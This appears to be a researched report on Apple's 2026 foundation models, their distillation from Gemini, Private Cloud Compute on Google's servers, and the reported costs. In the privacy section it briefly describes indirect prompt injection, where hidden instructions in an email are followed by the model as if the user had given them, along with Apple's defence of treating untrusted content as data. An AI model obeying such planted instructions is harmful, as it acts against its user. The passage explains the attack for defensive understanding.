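Apple briefly describes the training of all five models together. It began by greatly expanding pre-training, using the latest generation of cloud TPUs. All the models "shared a common initial foundation" before Apple specialized them for their different architectures and uses, adding abilities such as handling audio, understanding images and working with long documents.

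Apple then post-trained the models using supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, which Apple ran in several stages, a model produces answers, receives a score for them, and shifts toward the kind that score well. Finally, Apple adapted each model to the chips it would run on and compressed it through quantization-aware training, which rounds parameters to a few bits during training so that the model can adjust to the loss of precision.

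Apple lists its training data as public information, licensed or purchased material, open-source data, data from dedicated studies, and synthetic (computer-generated) data. It says it did not use its users' private data or their interactions with its products. If Apple trained on text generated by Gemini, that text would most naturally count as synthetic data, but Apple does not say where its synthetic data came from.

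### What Apple's executives said comes from Google

Apple filled part of this gap on June 8, when Craig Federighi, who runs its software engineering, and several colleagues spoke to reporters after the keynote at its developers' conference. 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI* transcribed much of what they said.

Federighi began by saying that Siri AI does not contain the Gemini app or its code. He said Apple does not use the models that Google deploys to its customers, or the systems Google uses to deliver them, and does not rely on Google Search for knowledge. He also said, "The amount of the Google Assistant we use is none."

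Federighi then described what Apple had built around the models. Software called the System Orchestrator receives each request and determines how to handle it. It can use actions inside apps, an index of the user's personal content, and whatever is on the screen. Models on the device handle speech and many requests, and the Orchestrator sends harder requests to the server models. For current events and general facts, Siri uses a World Knowledge Service that Apple says it developed over many years. Many of the problems with the 2024 version of Siri involved these surrounding parts, none of which came from Google, by Federighi's account.

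Federighi's denials were narrower than the headlines they produced. He was mostly ruling out Google's Gemini assistant, which *Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini* (Lovejoy, 2026) distinguishes from the Gemini models. He also ruled out the models that Google's customers get, but that does not exclude a Gemini model made specially for Apple. Bloomberg's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026) interpreted him this way, reporting that Apple relies on Google AI models that differ from the ones Google itself uses.

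Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, was more specific. He said that Core, Core Advanced, Cloud and the image model were all custom-built for Apple's chips, trained on proprietary data, and "refined using outputs from Gemini frontier models," meaning some of Google's most capable models. The quotation originally appeared in MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) and is taken here from MacDailyNews' reprint, *New Apple Foundation Models contain 'none' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026), because 9to5Mac's transcript has "outwards" for "outputs." In MacRumors' version, Subramanya also mentions reinforcement learning in the same sentence. MacRumors concluded that Google's contribution to these four models was distillation.

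Subramanya then described Cloud Pro differently. He called it Apple's most capable model, "with quality similar to Gemini frontier models," and explained where it runs. He did not say how Apple had made it or mention refining it on Gemini's outputs.

### What "based on Gemini" can mean

The joint statement left open whether Apple would start from Gemini's weights (its trained parameters) or train its own models on Gemini's outputs. Apple could also have adopted Google's methods and tools, such as its training recipes or its way of splitting text into tokens, while training everything itself. It may have done more than one of these.

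The evidence is strongest for Apple's use of Gemini's outputs in training. Subramanya, who is in charge of the models, described this on the record, and his account fits what The Information reported from an unnamed source in March. Apple had also used distillation before, when a stronger model helped train its device model in 2024. "Refined" suggests that Apple used Gemini's outputs toward the end of training, perhaps as model answers for fine-tuning. Apple has not said whether those outputs were only text or also included probabilities.

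There is some physical evidence on methods, but only for one model, Core Advanced. Simon found that it uses the same vocabulary of 262,144 tokens as Gemma 3, a family of open Google models that took the vocabulary from Gemini 2.0. Simon calls this the one part of Google that anyone can measure from outside. By itself it proves little about the contract, because Google releases the tokenizer for free with Gemma. But Apple had a good reason to want it, because a student model can copy a teacher's probabilities token by token only if both models divide text in the same way, and a shared vocabulary makes that straightforward. The safety models that run beside Core Advanced use a different, smaller vocabulary, so Apple did not switch everything to Google's. This evidence makes it more likely that Apple trained on Gemini's probabilities as well as its text, though Apple could have taken the vocabulary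 for another reason.

*Apple Reveals New AI Architecture Built Around Google Gemini Models* (Charlton, 2026) describes the new models as developed with Google "using the technologies behind the Gemini family." That wording is so broad that it would cover shared methods and almost anything else.

There is no direct evidence on whether Apple's models started from Gemini's weights. The best clue is Apple's statement that all five models shared a common initial foundation. "Foundation" probably refers to something like shared data, a shared tokenizer or a shared early stage of training, though taken literally it could mean that all five grew out of a single trained model, which might have been a version of Gemini. Core is a dense model with 3 billion parameters, Core Advanced has a sparse design from Apple's own research, and the image model does a different job. A developer can to some extent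 carry weights from one architecture to another by removing or duplicating parts, but this would be awkward across such a varied family. Apple also describes the pre-training as its own work, and Alphabet said in October that Apple was scaling up pre-training on Google's chips, which Apple would have less need to do if it were starting from finished Gemini weights.

Cloud Pro is the model most likely to use Gemini's own weights. Subramanya did not list it among the models that Apple had refined on Gemini's outputs. He compared its quality to that of Gemini's best models, which Apple's earlier server model had fallen far short of. And unless Apple dropped the custom 1.2-trillion-parameter Gemini model that Bloomberg reported, it must have used it somewhere. The simplest explanation is that Cloud Pro is that model or a successor to it, with further training by Apple. This is an inference, and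 Apple's statement that all five models began from a common foundation counts somewhat against it. A very large model that Apple trained itself with heavy help from Gemini would also fit what Subramanya said.

Journalists at the time disagreed about whether Apple's models were Gemini models. In MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced*, Federico Viticci read the announcement to mean that the cloud models were not Gemini models but had learned from Google's outputs. Lovejoy wrote three days later that Siri AI and Google's assistant both use Gemini models. Viticci's reading is right for Cloud and the image model, going by Subramanya, and Lovejoy's may be right for Cloud Pro, but neither fits the whole family.

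A student model can run without its teacher. If Apple lost access to Gemini, the four refined models would still technically work, whether or not the contract allowed Apple to keep using them, but Apple would lose Gemini as the teacher for the next generation. A model made from Gemini's own weights could also keep running, but Apple would have a weaker claim to call it its own technology.

### How much better the new models are

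Apple tested the new models mainly by having in-house graders compare their responses with those of the old models. The graders marked which response they preferred, based on criteria such as how well it followed instructions, whether it was true and how well it was presented.

The graders preferred AFM 3 Cloud on 64.7 percent of general text prompts and its 2025 predecessor on 8.7 percent. Presumably they had no preference on the remaining 26.6 percent. Apple says the gain held in every language group it tested. For questions about images, the figures were 37.8 and 9.6 percent, so the graders saw no clear difference in about half of the cases.

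The small on-device model, AFM 3 Core, improved less. Graders preferred it on 45.6 percent of text prompts and preferred the 2025 model on 23.3 percent. For images, Apple reports that Core won more than 61 percent of comparisons, excluding those in which graders had no preference. With the same exclusion, Core won about 66 percent of the text comparisons and Cloud won about 88 percent.

Apple also had graders score answers one at a time. AFM 3 Cloud scored about 36 percent higher than the 2025 model for overall satisfaction and 21 percent higher for following instructions. Cloud Pro scored roughly 10 percent higher than Cloud on text, and 14 percent higher on both image understanding and math. Apple reports only these relative gains, not the scores themselves. The 10 percent gain on text is modest for a model that supposedly matches Gemini's best. Distillation may have brought Cloud close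 to that level, or the test prompts may have been too easy to show a larger difference between the two.

Core Advanced outperformed the existing systems in tests of Siri's voices and dictation. Listeners rated the new voices 4.15 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.87 for the current ones. The gap was wider for conversational sentences, at 4.24 to 3.82. Apple says listeners clearly notice a difference of 0.1. In dictation, people preferred the new system's text 44.7 percent of the time and the old system's 17.6 percent. The model used only 1 billion of its parameters in both tests.

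In all of these tests, Apple compared its new models only with its own earlier ones. Outside researchers had found its 2025 server model well behind Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude, so even a large gain over that model could leave the new one behind its rivals, level with them or ahead. Apple does not give the number of prompts or graders, or any margin of error, and it was still improving the models when it tested them. DeepLearning.AI's article *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* noted that Apple had not yet published results on standard benchmarks, which would have allowed a comparison with other companies' models.

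The results also cannot show how much Google contributed. Between the two generations, Apple changed the architecture, did far more pre-training, expanded its post-training and added Gemini's outputs. To separate these effects, Apple would have to train and test a version without Gemini, and it has published no such experiment. The large gain in the year Apple turned to Google is consistent with Gemini having helped a lot, but doesn't prove that it did.

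### The promised technical report and the release of Siri AI

A technical report would normally answer many of these questions, and Apple promised one for "later this summer," with updated evaluations and benchmarks. The previous year, Apple had followed its June announcement with a full report on July 17, as Apple (2025) noted in an update to that announcement. This time, Apple was still only promising the report as of August 10, and it does not appear to have published one by early December. Simon wrote in late October that Apple had not released a model card (a developer's description of a model and its performance) for Core Advanced either. Apple did publish separate work on Siri's new voices, which explains how a device turns the model's output into sound with limited memory.

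Apple (2026) opened the new software to developers on June 8 and planned a public beta for July. On September 14, it released Siri AI on schedule as a beta for the iPhone, iPad, Mac, Apple Watch and Vision Pro headset. The beta was at first only in English, and Apple said that French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish would follow in October. Siri AI has the abilities that Apple first showed in June 2024 and its own app, where users can return to earlier conversations.

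Not everyone with a suitable device could use Siri AI. In June, Apple announced that it would be late in the European Union on iPhones and iPads, and blamed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large technology platforms. *Siri AI is here as Apple releases iOS 27, macOS Golden Gate* (Holt, 2026) reported on the day of the release that Apple had still not resolved the problems for users in the EU and China. Users who had access faced daily limits, with paid access to come later, according to AppleInsider's *Siri AI will launch in beta, complicated by daily usage caps* (2026).

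## Where the models run and who controls the data

Because Apple's Cloud Pro model runs in Google's data centers, text from people's messages and calendars can end up on machines that Google owns. Apple says nobody, including Google, can read it there. That claim depends on Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which Apple designed for its own servers and extended to Google's in June 2026. The design is strict, and outsiders have been able to examine the Apple-run part closely, but they have had much less information about the part at Google.

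### What happens to a request

Siri does as much as it can on the device and calls PCC when it needs a larger model, according to Apple's *Privacy and Security Group Lab* (2026), a question-and-answer session for developers. The device then sends only the data relevant to the request. The hardest requests go to Cloud Pro, and the others go to PCC servers with Apple's chips.

Wherever the model runs, it needs the request in unencrypted form. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data, but it was still too slow for large models in the cloud, according to *PCC* (2024), a review of Apple's design by the security firm Trail of Bits. Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is meant to ensure that only the software answering the request sees its contents.

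Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the 2024 description of the system of that name (PCC), explains how a device checks servers before sending them a request. The device first requests a server, or node, and a load balancer, the software that spreads work among the nodes, returns a small group that is likely to be free. Each node has a certificate showing that it is genuine PCC hardware and supplies an attestation, a signed record of the software it is running. The attestation includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the code, which would change if one character of the code changed. The device compares these fingerprints with a public log of the software Apple has released. It does not send the request to any node whose certificate is invalid or whose fingerprint is not in the log.

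The device then encrypts the request so that only the nodes that passed can decrypt it. The load balancer and the other equipment along the way do not have the keys. The request also passes through a third-party relay that hides the device's internet address from PCC.

Apple still has to know that a request comes from a legitimate device, without learning which one. For this it uses single-use credentials based on RSA blind signatures. The device picks a random token m and disguises it with a second random number r. The issuing server signs the disguised token with its secret exponent d, where e is the matching public exponent and n the public modulus:

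(m · rᵉ)ᵈ ≡ mᵈ · r (mod n)

The device divides by r to get mᵈ, a valid signature on a token the server has never received. With n = 33, e = 3, d = 7, a token of 5 and r = 2, the device sends 5 · 2³ = 40, which is 7 modulo 33. The server returns 7⁷, which is 28 modulo 33, and the device divides that by 2 to get 14. Anyone can check the signature by confirming that 14³ is 5 modulo 33. When the device later presents the token, the server can verify the signature but cannot link it to the earlier exchange, because it received only the number 7 then. Real systems use the same principle with numbers hundreds of digits long and additional steps.

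In some cases, one PCC node validates another's attestation on behalf of the user's device, a feature that Apple's PCC Security Guide calls transitive trust. The feature is listed on the guide's contents page, as captured in July 2026 by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' policies. Another entry on the page describes an agent that coordinates the use of tools across several nodes. A long task may therefore involve servers that the phone has never checked, and the user depends on the first node to have checked them properly.

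### The five requirements

Apple built PCC around five requirements. The first, stateless computation, means PCC may use personal data only to answer the request and must keep none of it afterward, even in logs. On Apple's nodes, the software deletes the data after responding. As a backstop, the Secure Enclave, a security processor in Apple's chips, creates a new random encryption key for the node's data storage at every restart and never saves it, so any data left from before the restart becomes unreadable.

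In 2024 Apple wrote that PCC would retain no user data "in any form" after returning a response. The system now has a component for multi-turn conversations, which carries a limited amount of information from one request to the next. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (Chung and Badhe, 2026) explains that this includes an encrypted cache of the model's intermediate calculations. Between turns, PCC cannot read the cache without keys from the user's device. This protects the data well, but it is a weaker promise than retaining nothing.

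Apple also requires enforceable guarantees, meaning that privacy must come from technical limits that can be analyzed rather than from policy or employees' good behavior. For example, a load balancer might log all its traffic during troubleshooting, but PCC's load balancers have no decryption keys, so those logs would not expose prompts. PCC nodes run only code that Apple has signed.

The rule against privileged runtime access applies to Apple's own engineers. In an ordinary data center, administrators can log in to a server during an outage, and so can anyone who steals their passwords. Apple left remote login and debugging tools out of PCC nodes. Logs and metrics can leave a node only if Apple has specified them in advance.

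Non-targetability means that an attacker should not be able to go after one person's data without attacking the whole system. Suppose someone takes over a single node and wants a particular journalist's requests. The load balancer cannot steer them there, because it does not know whose they are. Each request is also readable only by the small group of nodes the device chose. If that group were 10 nodes picked evenly from 1,000, the compromised node could decrypt about 1 percent of requests, from people the attacker could not choose. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

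The last requirement is verifiable transparency. Apple publishes the software for every production version of PCC, and researchers can confirm that it matches the fingerprints in the log. The log is append-only, so Apple cannot quietly remove a release. But Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software, so a phone may accept a version that no outsider has yet been able to examine. The phone's check proves that Apple has publicly logged the software, which makes cheating risky, but not that anyone has found it safe.

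### How Google's machines are supposed to meet them

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, published on June 8, 2026, says that the five requirements stay the same on Google Cloud and only the implementation changes. That change is large, because Apple designs the processor, writes the operating system and inspects the hardware for its own servers, but on Google Cloud it has to meet the same requirements with parts made by three other companies.

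Cloud companies normally run a customer's software in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. The host software can usually read the virtual machine's memory. Confidential computing prevents this by using hardware to encrypt and isolate the data during processing. Intel's version, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), protects the virtual machine on the main processor. Nvidia's version extends the protection to its Blackwell graphics processors (GPUs), which do the heavy calculations for the model. Nvidia also lists encrypted links between components and GPU attestation as features.

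*Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), Google's account of the project, describes the company's Titan chip as a hardware root of trust that helps protect the startup process and the machine itself. Later security checks depend on the root of trust, so if an attacker controls it, those checks can pass when they should fail.

If attestation relied on Titan alone, Apple would have to trust Google to vouch for its own systems. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, Apple therefore requires software attestation to rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* concludes that compromising Intel, Nvidia or Google alone would not break the chain. That is a fair reading for attestation, but the rule protects only against false reports about what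 software is running, not against a flaw in the hardware that isolates it.

Google Cloud's release notes mention one such flaw, a vulnerability in Intel's TDX firmware whose security bulletin has a 2026 number. Nothing connects it to PCC, but it shows why Apple says it does not rely solely on confidential computing, particularly against side-channel attacks. These attacks infer secrets from clues such as how long an operation takes.

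Apple's main extra precaution is to require the host software, along with the firmware, to be open to verification and free of privileged access. Confidential computing is meant to keep data safe even when the host is hostile, so a customer might otherwise ignore what the host runs. According to Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, Apple and Google built an open-source host stack to meet this requirement. An attacker then has to get past the hardware isolation from a host that contains no convenient tools for doing so.

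Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in PCC, to make it hard for anyone to add an altered server without leaving a trace. Apple did not say in June whether the public could read this ledger. For its own servers, Apple takes high-resolution images of the components, seals each machine with a tamper switch and has an outside observer monitor the checks. It has announced no equivalent inspection at Google, so it may have to rely more on the ledger and the separate roots of trust there.

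Several smaller protections come from the original design. One isolated process handles incoming network data, shared model software restarts after a short time, and a separate virtual machine holds the decryption keys.

Cloud Pro runs on Nvidia's chips, which is a little surprising because Apple trained its models on Google's TPUs. Apple has not given a reason. One advantage is that Nvidia's chips add another independent company to the chain of trust. With TPUs, Google would have supplied both the accelerator and Titan.

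### Who controls what

Google owns and houses the machines, supplies Titan and helped build the host software. Apple controls the PCC software, and Apple devices trust only versions that Apple has cryptographically approved. If Google installed a modified version that copied requests, phones would not find its fingerprint in the log and would not send it any data. By design, Google has no control over what the software does with a user's data, but it could stop Cloud Pro from working by switching off the machines.

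Users have to trust Google much less than they would with an ordinary cloud service, but they still have to trust it somewhat, because Google makes one of the security chips and presumably controls physical access to the servers. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) goes further and says the arrangement does not transfer trust to Google Cloud, which is too strong.

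Federighi also overstated Apple's separation from Google. In 9to5Mac's transcript, he denied that Apple uses Google's systems for delivering models, which is true only in the sense that Apple doesn't use the service through which Google's customers reach Gemini. Apple does use Google's data centers and what Patil and Lagar-Cavilla call Google's core Confidential Computing platform.

Apple collects some information about requests. As of December 2025, its privacy notice listed the approximate size of the request and response, the features involved and the time taken, but not the content. Google can presumably measure how much encrypted traffic arrives at its buildings, but the relay and the anonymous credentials should prevent it from connecting that traffic to a person.

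### What Google confirmed about user data

Google's part in the assurances about data is smaller than some of the January coverage implied. Google does not appear to have made a separate promise that month that it would receive no user data. AppleInsider wrote on January 12 that Google itself had confirmed that Siri would operate under PCC and Apple's rules, and compared this with Siri's ChatGPT integration, in which OpenAI is not allowed to train on users' data. But the words it quoted came from the joint statement, which does not mention Google's access to data.

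In June, Apple and Nvidia explicitly denied that anyone else could access users' data. Apple's Craig Federighi said that requests are "never stored" and "never accessible to anyone," Bloomberg reported, and Nvidia wrote that not even the system's builders can look at users' data or conversations. Google's engineers wrote that confidential computing "helps prevent unauthorized access," which is a better description because it allows for the possibility that a protection might fail.

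These statements all concern PCC, and people's data can still reach Google from an iPhone in other ways. Apple's engineers told developers at the June session that PCC's guarantees do not apply when an app sends data to an outside company's model, such as one from Google or Anthropic. The Next Web reported before the conference that iOS 27 would also let users install rival chatbots, including Gemini, and send Siri questions to them, so anyone who chose Gemini would be sending those questions to Google.

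### The January promise after June

In January, the companies promised that Apple Intelligence would continue to run on Apple devices and PCC. This was commonly read to mean Apple's machines, and Apple's documents supported that reading. The December 2025 privacy notice said PCC processed requests "on Apple silicon servers," and in 2024 Apple had called its custom-built hardware the root of trust for the whole system. MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) noted that PCC had run only on Apple silicon in Apple's data centers until June.

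Before the June conference, Gurman pointed out that Apple had promised to use PCC for the new Siri but had not confirmed that it would rely on the same chips and data centers, according to The Next Web.

The wording of the promise stayed the same, but the meaning of the name changed. It had referred to a set of Apple machines that met five requirements, and it now refers to any machines that Apple says meet them. Apple can reasonably argue that the requirements were always what protected users, and that the brand of processor was only a means of meeting them. Still, a reader in January could not have known that the promise allowed for Google's data centers. Apple must at least have been considering using them by then, because a system this complicated is unlikely to have been designed and built between January and June.

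### The objections and Apple's answers

The most serious objection in June came from Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy*, which argued that people would largely have to take Apple's word for the security of the Google-hosted part until Apple opened it to the kind of outside inspection it invites for PCC. Apple said it would do so by publishing all the software, providing research tools and giving researchers access to live nodes through its bounty program, which pays people who report security flaws. That would answer the objection, but only once Apple has done it.

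Jonathan Sandhu, a defense and enterprise systems architect whom InfoQ quotes, raised the possibility that Google would have to comply with a government demand that would not have reached Apple. He noted that Apple has fought such demands in court, while Google "has a different history."

The design addresses this fairly well. If it works, a government that ordered Google to hand over stored conversations would get nothing readable, because Google has no keys. If ordered to intercept future conversations, Google would have to defeat the hardware protections, and even then it could not pick out a named person's requests. It would be easier for the government to force Apple to approve different software, but Apple would have to put that version in the public log. The move to Google's data centers does add a company that a government can pressure, and how much that matters depends on whether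 the hardware protections hold up.

Sandhu also called the system an engineering solution to "a business dependency problem," meaning that Apple needed Google's technology and had to use it without giving up its reputation for privacy. Sandhu is probably right about the motive, but the motive doesn't determine whether the protections work. Apple also has reason to build them well because its reputation is at stake.

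Another worry is how much the assistant can see on the phone, which would be a problem even if Apple owned every server. In *How to Limit What Apple’s New Siri AI Can Access*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Klosowski (2026) said the new Siri is more useful but has "deeper access" to what is on the phone. Apple has merged Siri with Spotlight, the iPhone's search tool, so someone who pulls down the screen to look for an app is now also using Siri. Encryption cannot stop an assistant from misusing its access, according to Scientific American. An email might contain hidden instructions that the model follows as if the user had given them, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. Apple's engineers said in June that they limit what the model may do and treat untrusted content as data rather than instructions. These measures reduce the harm an attack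 can do but do not rule one out.

In *Apple Intelligence Management*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple product manager said that Apple provides no way for employers to restrict Apple Intelligence to on-device processing, though they can manage or turn off individual features.

### What has happened since June

In June, Apple wrote that PCC on Google Cloud would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections throughout the summer preview period." It did not list which protections were still missing.

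On July 6, Christoffel (2026), in *Apple adds new popup for AI features*, reported that Apple had begun asking permission before sending certain data to Google Cloud, both in iOS 27, which was still in testing, and in iOS 26, the public version. According to The Eastleigh Voice's *Apple introduces new privacy warning for AI features using Google Cloud*, the prompt appeared in shape-generation tools in Apple's iWork apps on iOS 26 and in similar tools in Freeform on iOS 27. Naming Google in the prompt was unusually open for Apple, which usually hides its suppliers. Users outside the preview could decline, but if they agreed, their requests could go to Google's data centers while Apple, according to its own schedule, was still completing the protections.

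Ivan Krstić, who leads security engineering at Apple, ranked cloud AI systems on four levels at the Confidential Computing Summit in June, Converge Digest reports. Level 0 relies largely on policies, and Level 1 adds a sealed environment that others can audit. Level 2 adds public verification, anonymous requests and non-targetability. Level 3 adds defenses against side channels and hardware supply-chain tampering, and minimizes the need to trust the cloud provider. The scale is useful for comparing services, but Apple drew it up, and the top level closely matches Apple's own design.

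No announcement that Apple finished the phase-in has surfaced. Apple's security research blog published nothing between the June 8 announcement and a September 15 post about verifying photographs. Apple may have finished the work without saying so, as companies often do. But it had told the public that the protections were incomplete, so people who used Siri AI after its September release had reason to expect Apple to tell them when the protections were complete.

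According to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), the Security Guide expanded on July 7, when its main page began to list chapters on subjects such as conversations, speech and tool use. None of the chapter titles mentions Google Cloud, Intel or Nvidia, although a chapter with a general title could cover them. ConductAtlas found another small change on August 14, and that version was still current on October 21. Apple had promised the Google Cloud update for "later this year," so it was not yet overdue in early December.

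There is no sign that the promised research access to Google-hosted nodes has begun. For the original PCC, Apple made its guide, a virtual research environment and bounties available to everyone in October 2024, according to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. That environment simulates a node on a Mac with Apple's chips, so it is not a substitute for examining a server with Intel and Nvidia processors.

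Independent audits do not yet fill the gap. Ernst & Young examines how Apple sets up and protects PCC nodes. The latest report Apple listed in July covers the year to April 30, 2026, which ended before the extension to Google was public. Apple says these audits give no assurance about its AI services.

Chung and Badhe, who work for Google but did not write on its behalf, reviewed PCC's documents up to September 14. On a scale from 0 to 3, they gave PCC a 2 for its rules on retaining data and a 1 each for limiting access to data, separating different contexts and accountability. They could not determine a score for how well it tells users where their data is going. Microsoft's Recall, which takes snapshots of a user's screen, received the same scores. The scores measure what the published evidence supports, so they do not rank the products by safety. A 3 would have required tests that nobody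 had published. Chung and Badhe also point out that attestation can show which software is running but not whether that software uses data appropriately for the task. They did not assess the Google-hosted nodes separately.

*Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), from the security company Sentry, describes the most notable outside finding, a flaw in Apple's own software for setting up PCC nodes that compromised the system's privacy and security guarantees. Sentry's founder, Drinor Selmanaj, found it using Apple's research environment. Apple paid $150,000 for the report (Amir, 2026, *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability*). Outside inspection worked as Apple intended, but it also revealed a serious problem in a system Apple had promoted as exceptionally secure. Outsiders have had far less opportunity to look for similar flaws in the Google-hosted version, so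 the absence of reported ones is weak evidence that it has none.

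## What Apple reportedly pays

Apple and Google have not disclosed what Apple pays for access to Gemini, for training time on Google's chips or for the Google servers that run Cloud Pro. The most commonly cited figure, about $1 billion a year, comes from a single report in November 2025, when the companies were still negotiating. It probably doesn't cover everything Apple now buys from Google.

### The source of the $1 billion figure

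On November 5, 2025, Bloomberg reported that Apple was "planning to pay about $1 billion a year" for the 1.2-trillion-parameter Gemini model that would help run the new Siri. Its sources, who had knowledge of the matter, asked for anonymity because the talks were private. Google declined to comment and Apple did not respond, according to APH Networks' *Apple to Reportedly Pay Google $1 Billion a Year*, which reprints a CNET article.

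Bloomberg was describing a plan, so the final price may have been different. Its sources also spoke of a payment for one model, whereas the agreement announced in January covers a generation of Apple's models and Google's cloud technology. Either the deal grew after early November or the sources mentioned only its most prominent part.

Other outlets stated the figure with more certainty as they repeated it. By mid-January, heise's *Siri 2.0* described Apple as "likely paying" that amount, but gave no new evidence that the plan had become a payment. The figure is still somewhat credible, because Bloomberg named the right partner two months early and no later report has given a different annual price. A year later, *Apple, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter's analysis of Apple's annual report, still used it as the benchmark. The figure is best understood as the price the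 companies were discussing in early November 2025.

### Anthropic's higher price

Anthropic would have cost Apple $1.5 billion a year, according to another Bloomberg report that APH Networks mentions. Gurman later said that Anthropic had wanted several billion dollars a year, with steep increases. The two accounts fit together if $1.5 billion was the starting price. If that price had doubled every year, for example, Apple would have paid 1.5 + 3 + 6 = $10.5 billion over three years, compared with $3 billion for Google at a flat $1 billion. (The doubling is only an illustration.)

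The increases would also help explain why price decided the contest. A difference of $500 million a year is small for Apple. MacDailyNews' *Apple’s capital-light AI strategy propels free cash flow to $136.1 billion* (2026) reports that Apple had $136.1 billion in free cash flow, the cash left after running and investing in the business, in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. A price that kept rising would have been harder to accept, especially for an assistant that Apple includes with its devices. Apple and Anthropic have not confirmed either account.

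### The Financial Times report and the $5 billion estimate

The Financial Times published the only other substantial report on the money a few days after the January announcement. It cited a person familiar with the agreement, who said Apple would buy the technology through a cloud computing contract and that its payments could eventually total "several billion dollars." Pixel Envy's *Google Gemini to Provide Foundation for Some Apple Intelligence Features* quotes the passage.

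9to5Mac took this as rough confirmation of the $1 billion figure, since several billion dollars over several years is about a billion a year. The two reports are consistent, but the second adds little support to the first because the newspaper gave no annual amount or number of years. Apple would pay $600 million a year if the total were $3 billion over five years, but $3 billion a year if it were $9 billion over three years.

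The same article quoted Gene Munster of the investment firm Deepwater Asset Management, who estimated that the contract could be worth $5 billion to Google. Munster did not attribute the number to anyone involved in the deal, and the coverage gives no calculation or time period for it. His estimate is therefore not a second source for the price, and it may be Bloomberg's figure of $1 billion a year multiplied by a guess that the contract lasts five years.

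Several outlets made both numbers sound more certain than they were. MacRumors' *Apple's Google Gemini Deal Could Be Worth $5 Billion* credited the estimate to an analyst in its first sentence, but then used "the $5 billion figure" to compare the deal with other companies' spending on AI. It also wrote that the contract "will see Apple pay" several billion dollars, and 9to5Mac put "will pay billions" in its headline, whereas the Financial Times had written "could." The difference matters because the total under a cloud contract may depend on how much the customer uses.

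### How a cloud contract differs from a license

A license gives a customer the right to use a technology, for a fee that may be fixed or depend on sales or use. The customer usually runs the technology on its own machines and pays for those separately. Under a cloud contract, the customer pays for computing as a service, such as hours on a chip, storage or answers from a model.

Large cloud customers often commit to spending a minimum amount over several years in return for lower prices. A customer that commits to $3 billion over three years and uses $3.5 billion worth of services pays $3.5 billion. If it uses only $2 billion worth, it typically still owes $3 billion. A fixed license fee of $1 billion a year would total $3 billion regardless of use. Nobody has reported whether Apple committed to a minimum, but such a contract would explain why the Financial Times' source could say only what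 Apple might end up paying.

The two kinds of contract also appear differently in the companies' accounts. Google would record cloud revenue as it delivered the service, and any commitment Apple had not yet used would count toward Google Cloud's backlog. When a customer licenses software to run itself, the seller generally records a fixed fee once the customer can start using it, so much of the revenue can be recorded at the start.

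Apple would expense cloud bills as they arose. The cost of training models would normally go into research and development, but the cost of answering users' requests is recorded elsewhere, as Kevan Parekh explained on the November 2, 2026 earnings call. Apple charges Siri AI's server costs to its Services business, which includes iCloud and the App Store, according to *Apple's AI research lifts its quarterly costs by up to 13%* (Rijo, 2026). For a multi-year license, Apple could instead record an asset at the start, along with a debt for the remaining payments, and spread the cost over the license's term.

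One contract can contain both a software license and a cloud service. US accounting rules treat hosted software as licensed if the customer has the right to take the software without a large penalty and could realistically run it elsewhere. The Information reported in March that Apple had "complete access" to Gemini in its own data centers. If so, Apple may well meet this test, and part of what the Financial Times called a cloud computing contract could appear in Apple's accounts as a license.

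### What the $1 billion could cover

Bloomberg's figure most clearly covers Apple's access to the model. Hosting is the part of the current arrangement it is least likely to cover, because in November 2025 the press expected the model to run on Apple's own servers, as APH Networks' reprint describes. Apple revealed in June 2026 that it was using Nvidia's GPUs at Google. The companies may have planned this from the start and included it in the price. The Financial Times' description in January suggests that Google's computing was part of the deal by then, though it could have meant only training.

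Apple was already renting TPUs before it wanted Gemini, so it must have had an arrangement to pay for them. Training on the scale of 2024 would fit easily within $1 billion. Apple used 8,192 chips for its server model that year. Running that many nonstop for a year would take about 72 million chip-hours (8,192 × 8,760), which would cost about $144 million at an assumed $2 each. But Apple has since greatly expanded its training, on newer chips, and has not said how many it uses.

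The cost of hosting depends on how many Siri requests Cloud Pro handles. Apple's chief executive, John Ternus, said on the November call that Siri receives more than 2.5 billion requests a day, Rijo reports. That number includes requests to the old Siri and requests that never leave the device. If Cloud Pro handled 1 percent of them, at an assumed cost of one cent each, hosting would cost $250,000 a day, or about $91 million a year. At 10 percent, it would cost about $913 million a year, leaving about $87 million of the $1 billion for the model and training. Neither Apple nor Google has published the actual share or the cost per request.

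Apple's daily limits on Siri AI and its plan to sell more capacity to heavy users suggest that it is watching these costs. Apple might be doing both because its payments to Google rise with use, or only to reduce the load on its own servers.

The $1 billion was probably the price of the model, and Apple's total payments to Google Cloud are probably higher. Apple paid for TPUs before the agreement, and it now uses more of them along with the GPUs. This interpretation could be wrong if the companies agreed on one price for everything after Bloomberg's report. It is also unknown whether there is one contract or several, what Apple pays per hour or per request, and whether its older purchases of iCloud storage from Google count toward any minimum.

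### How large $1 billion is for each company

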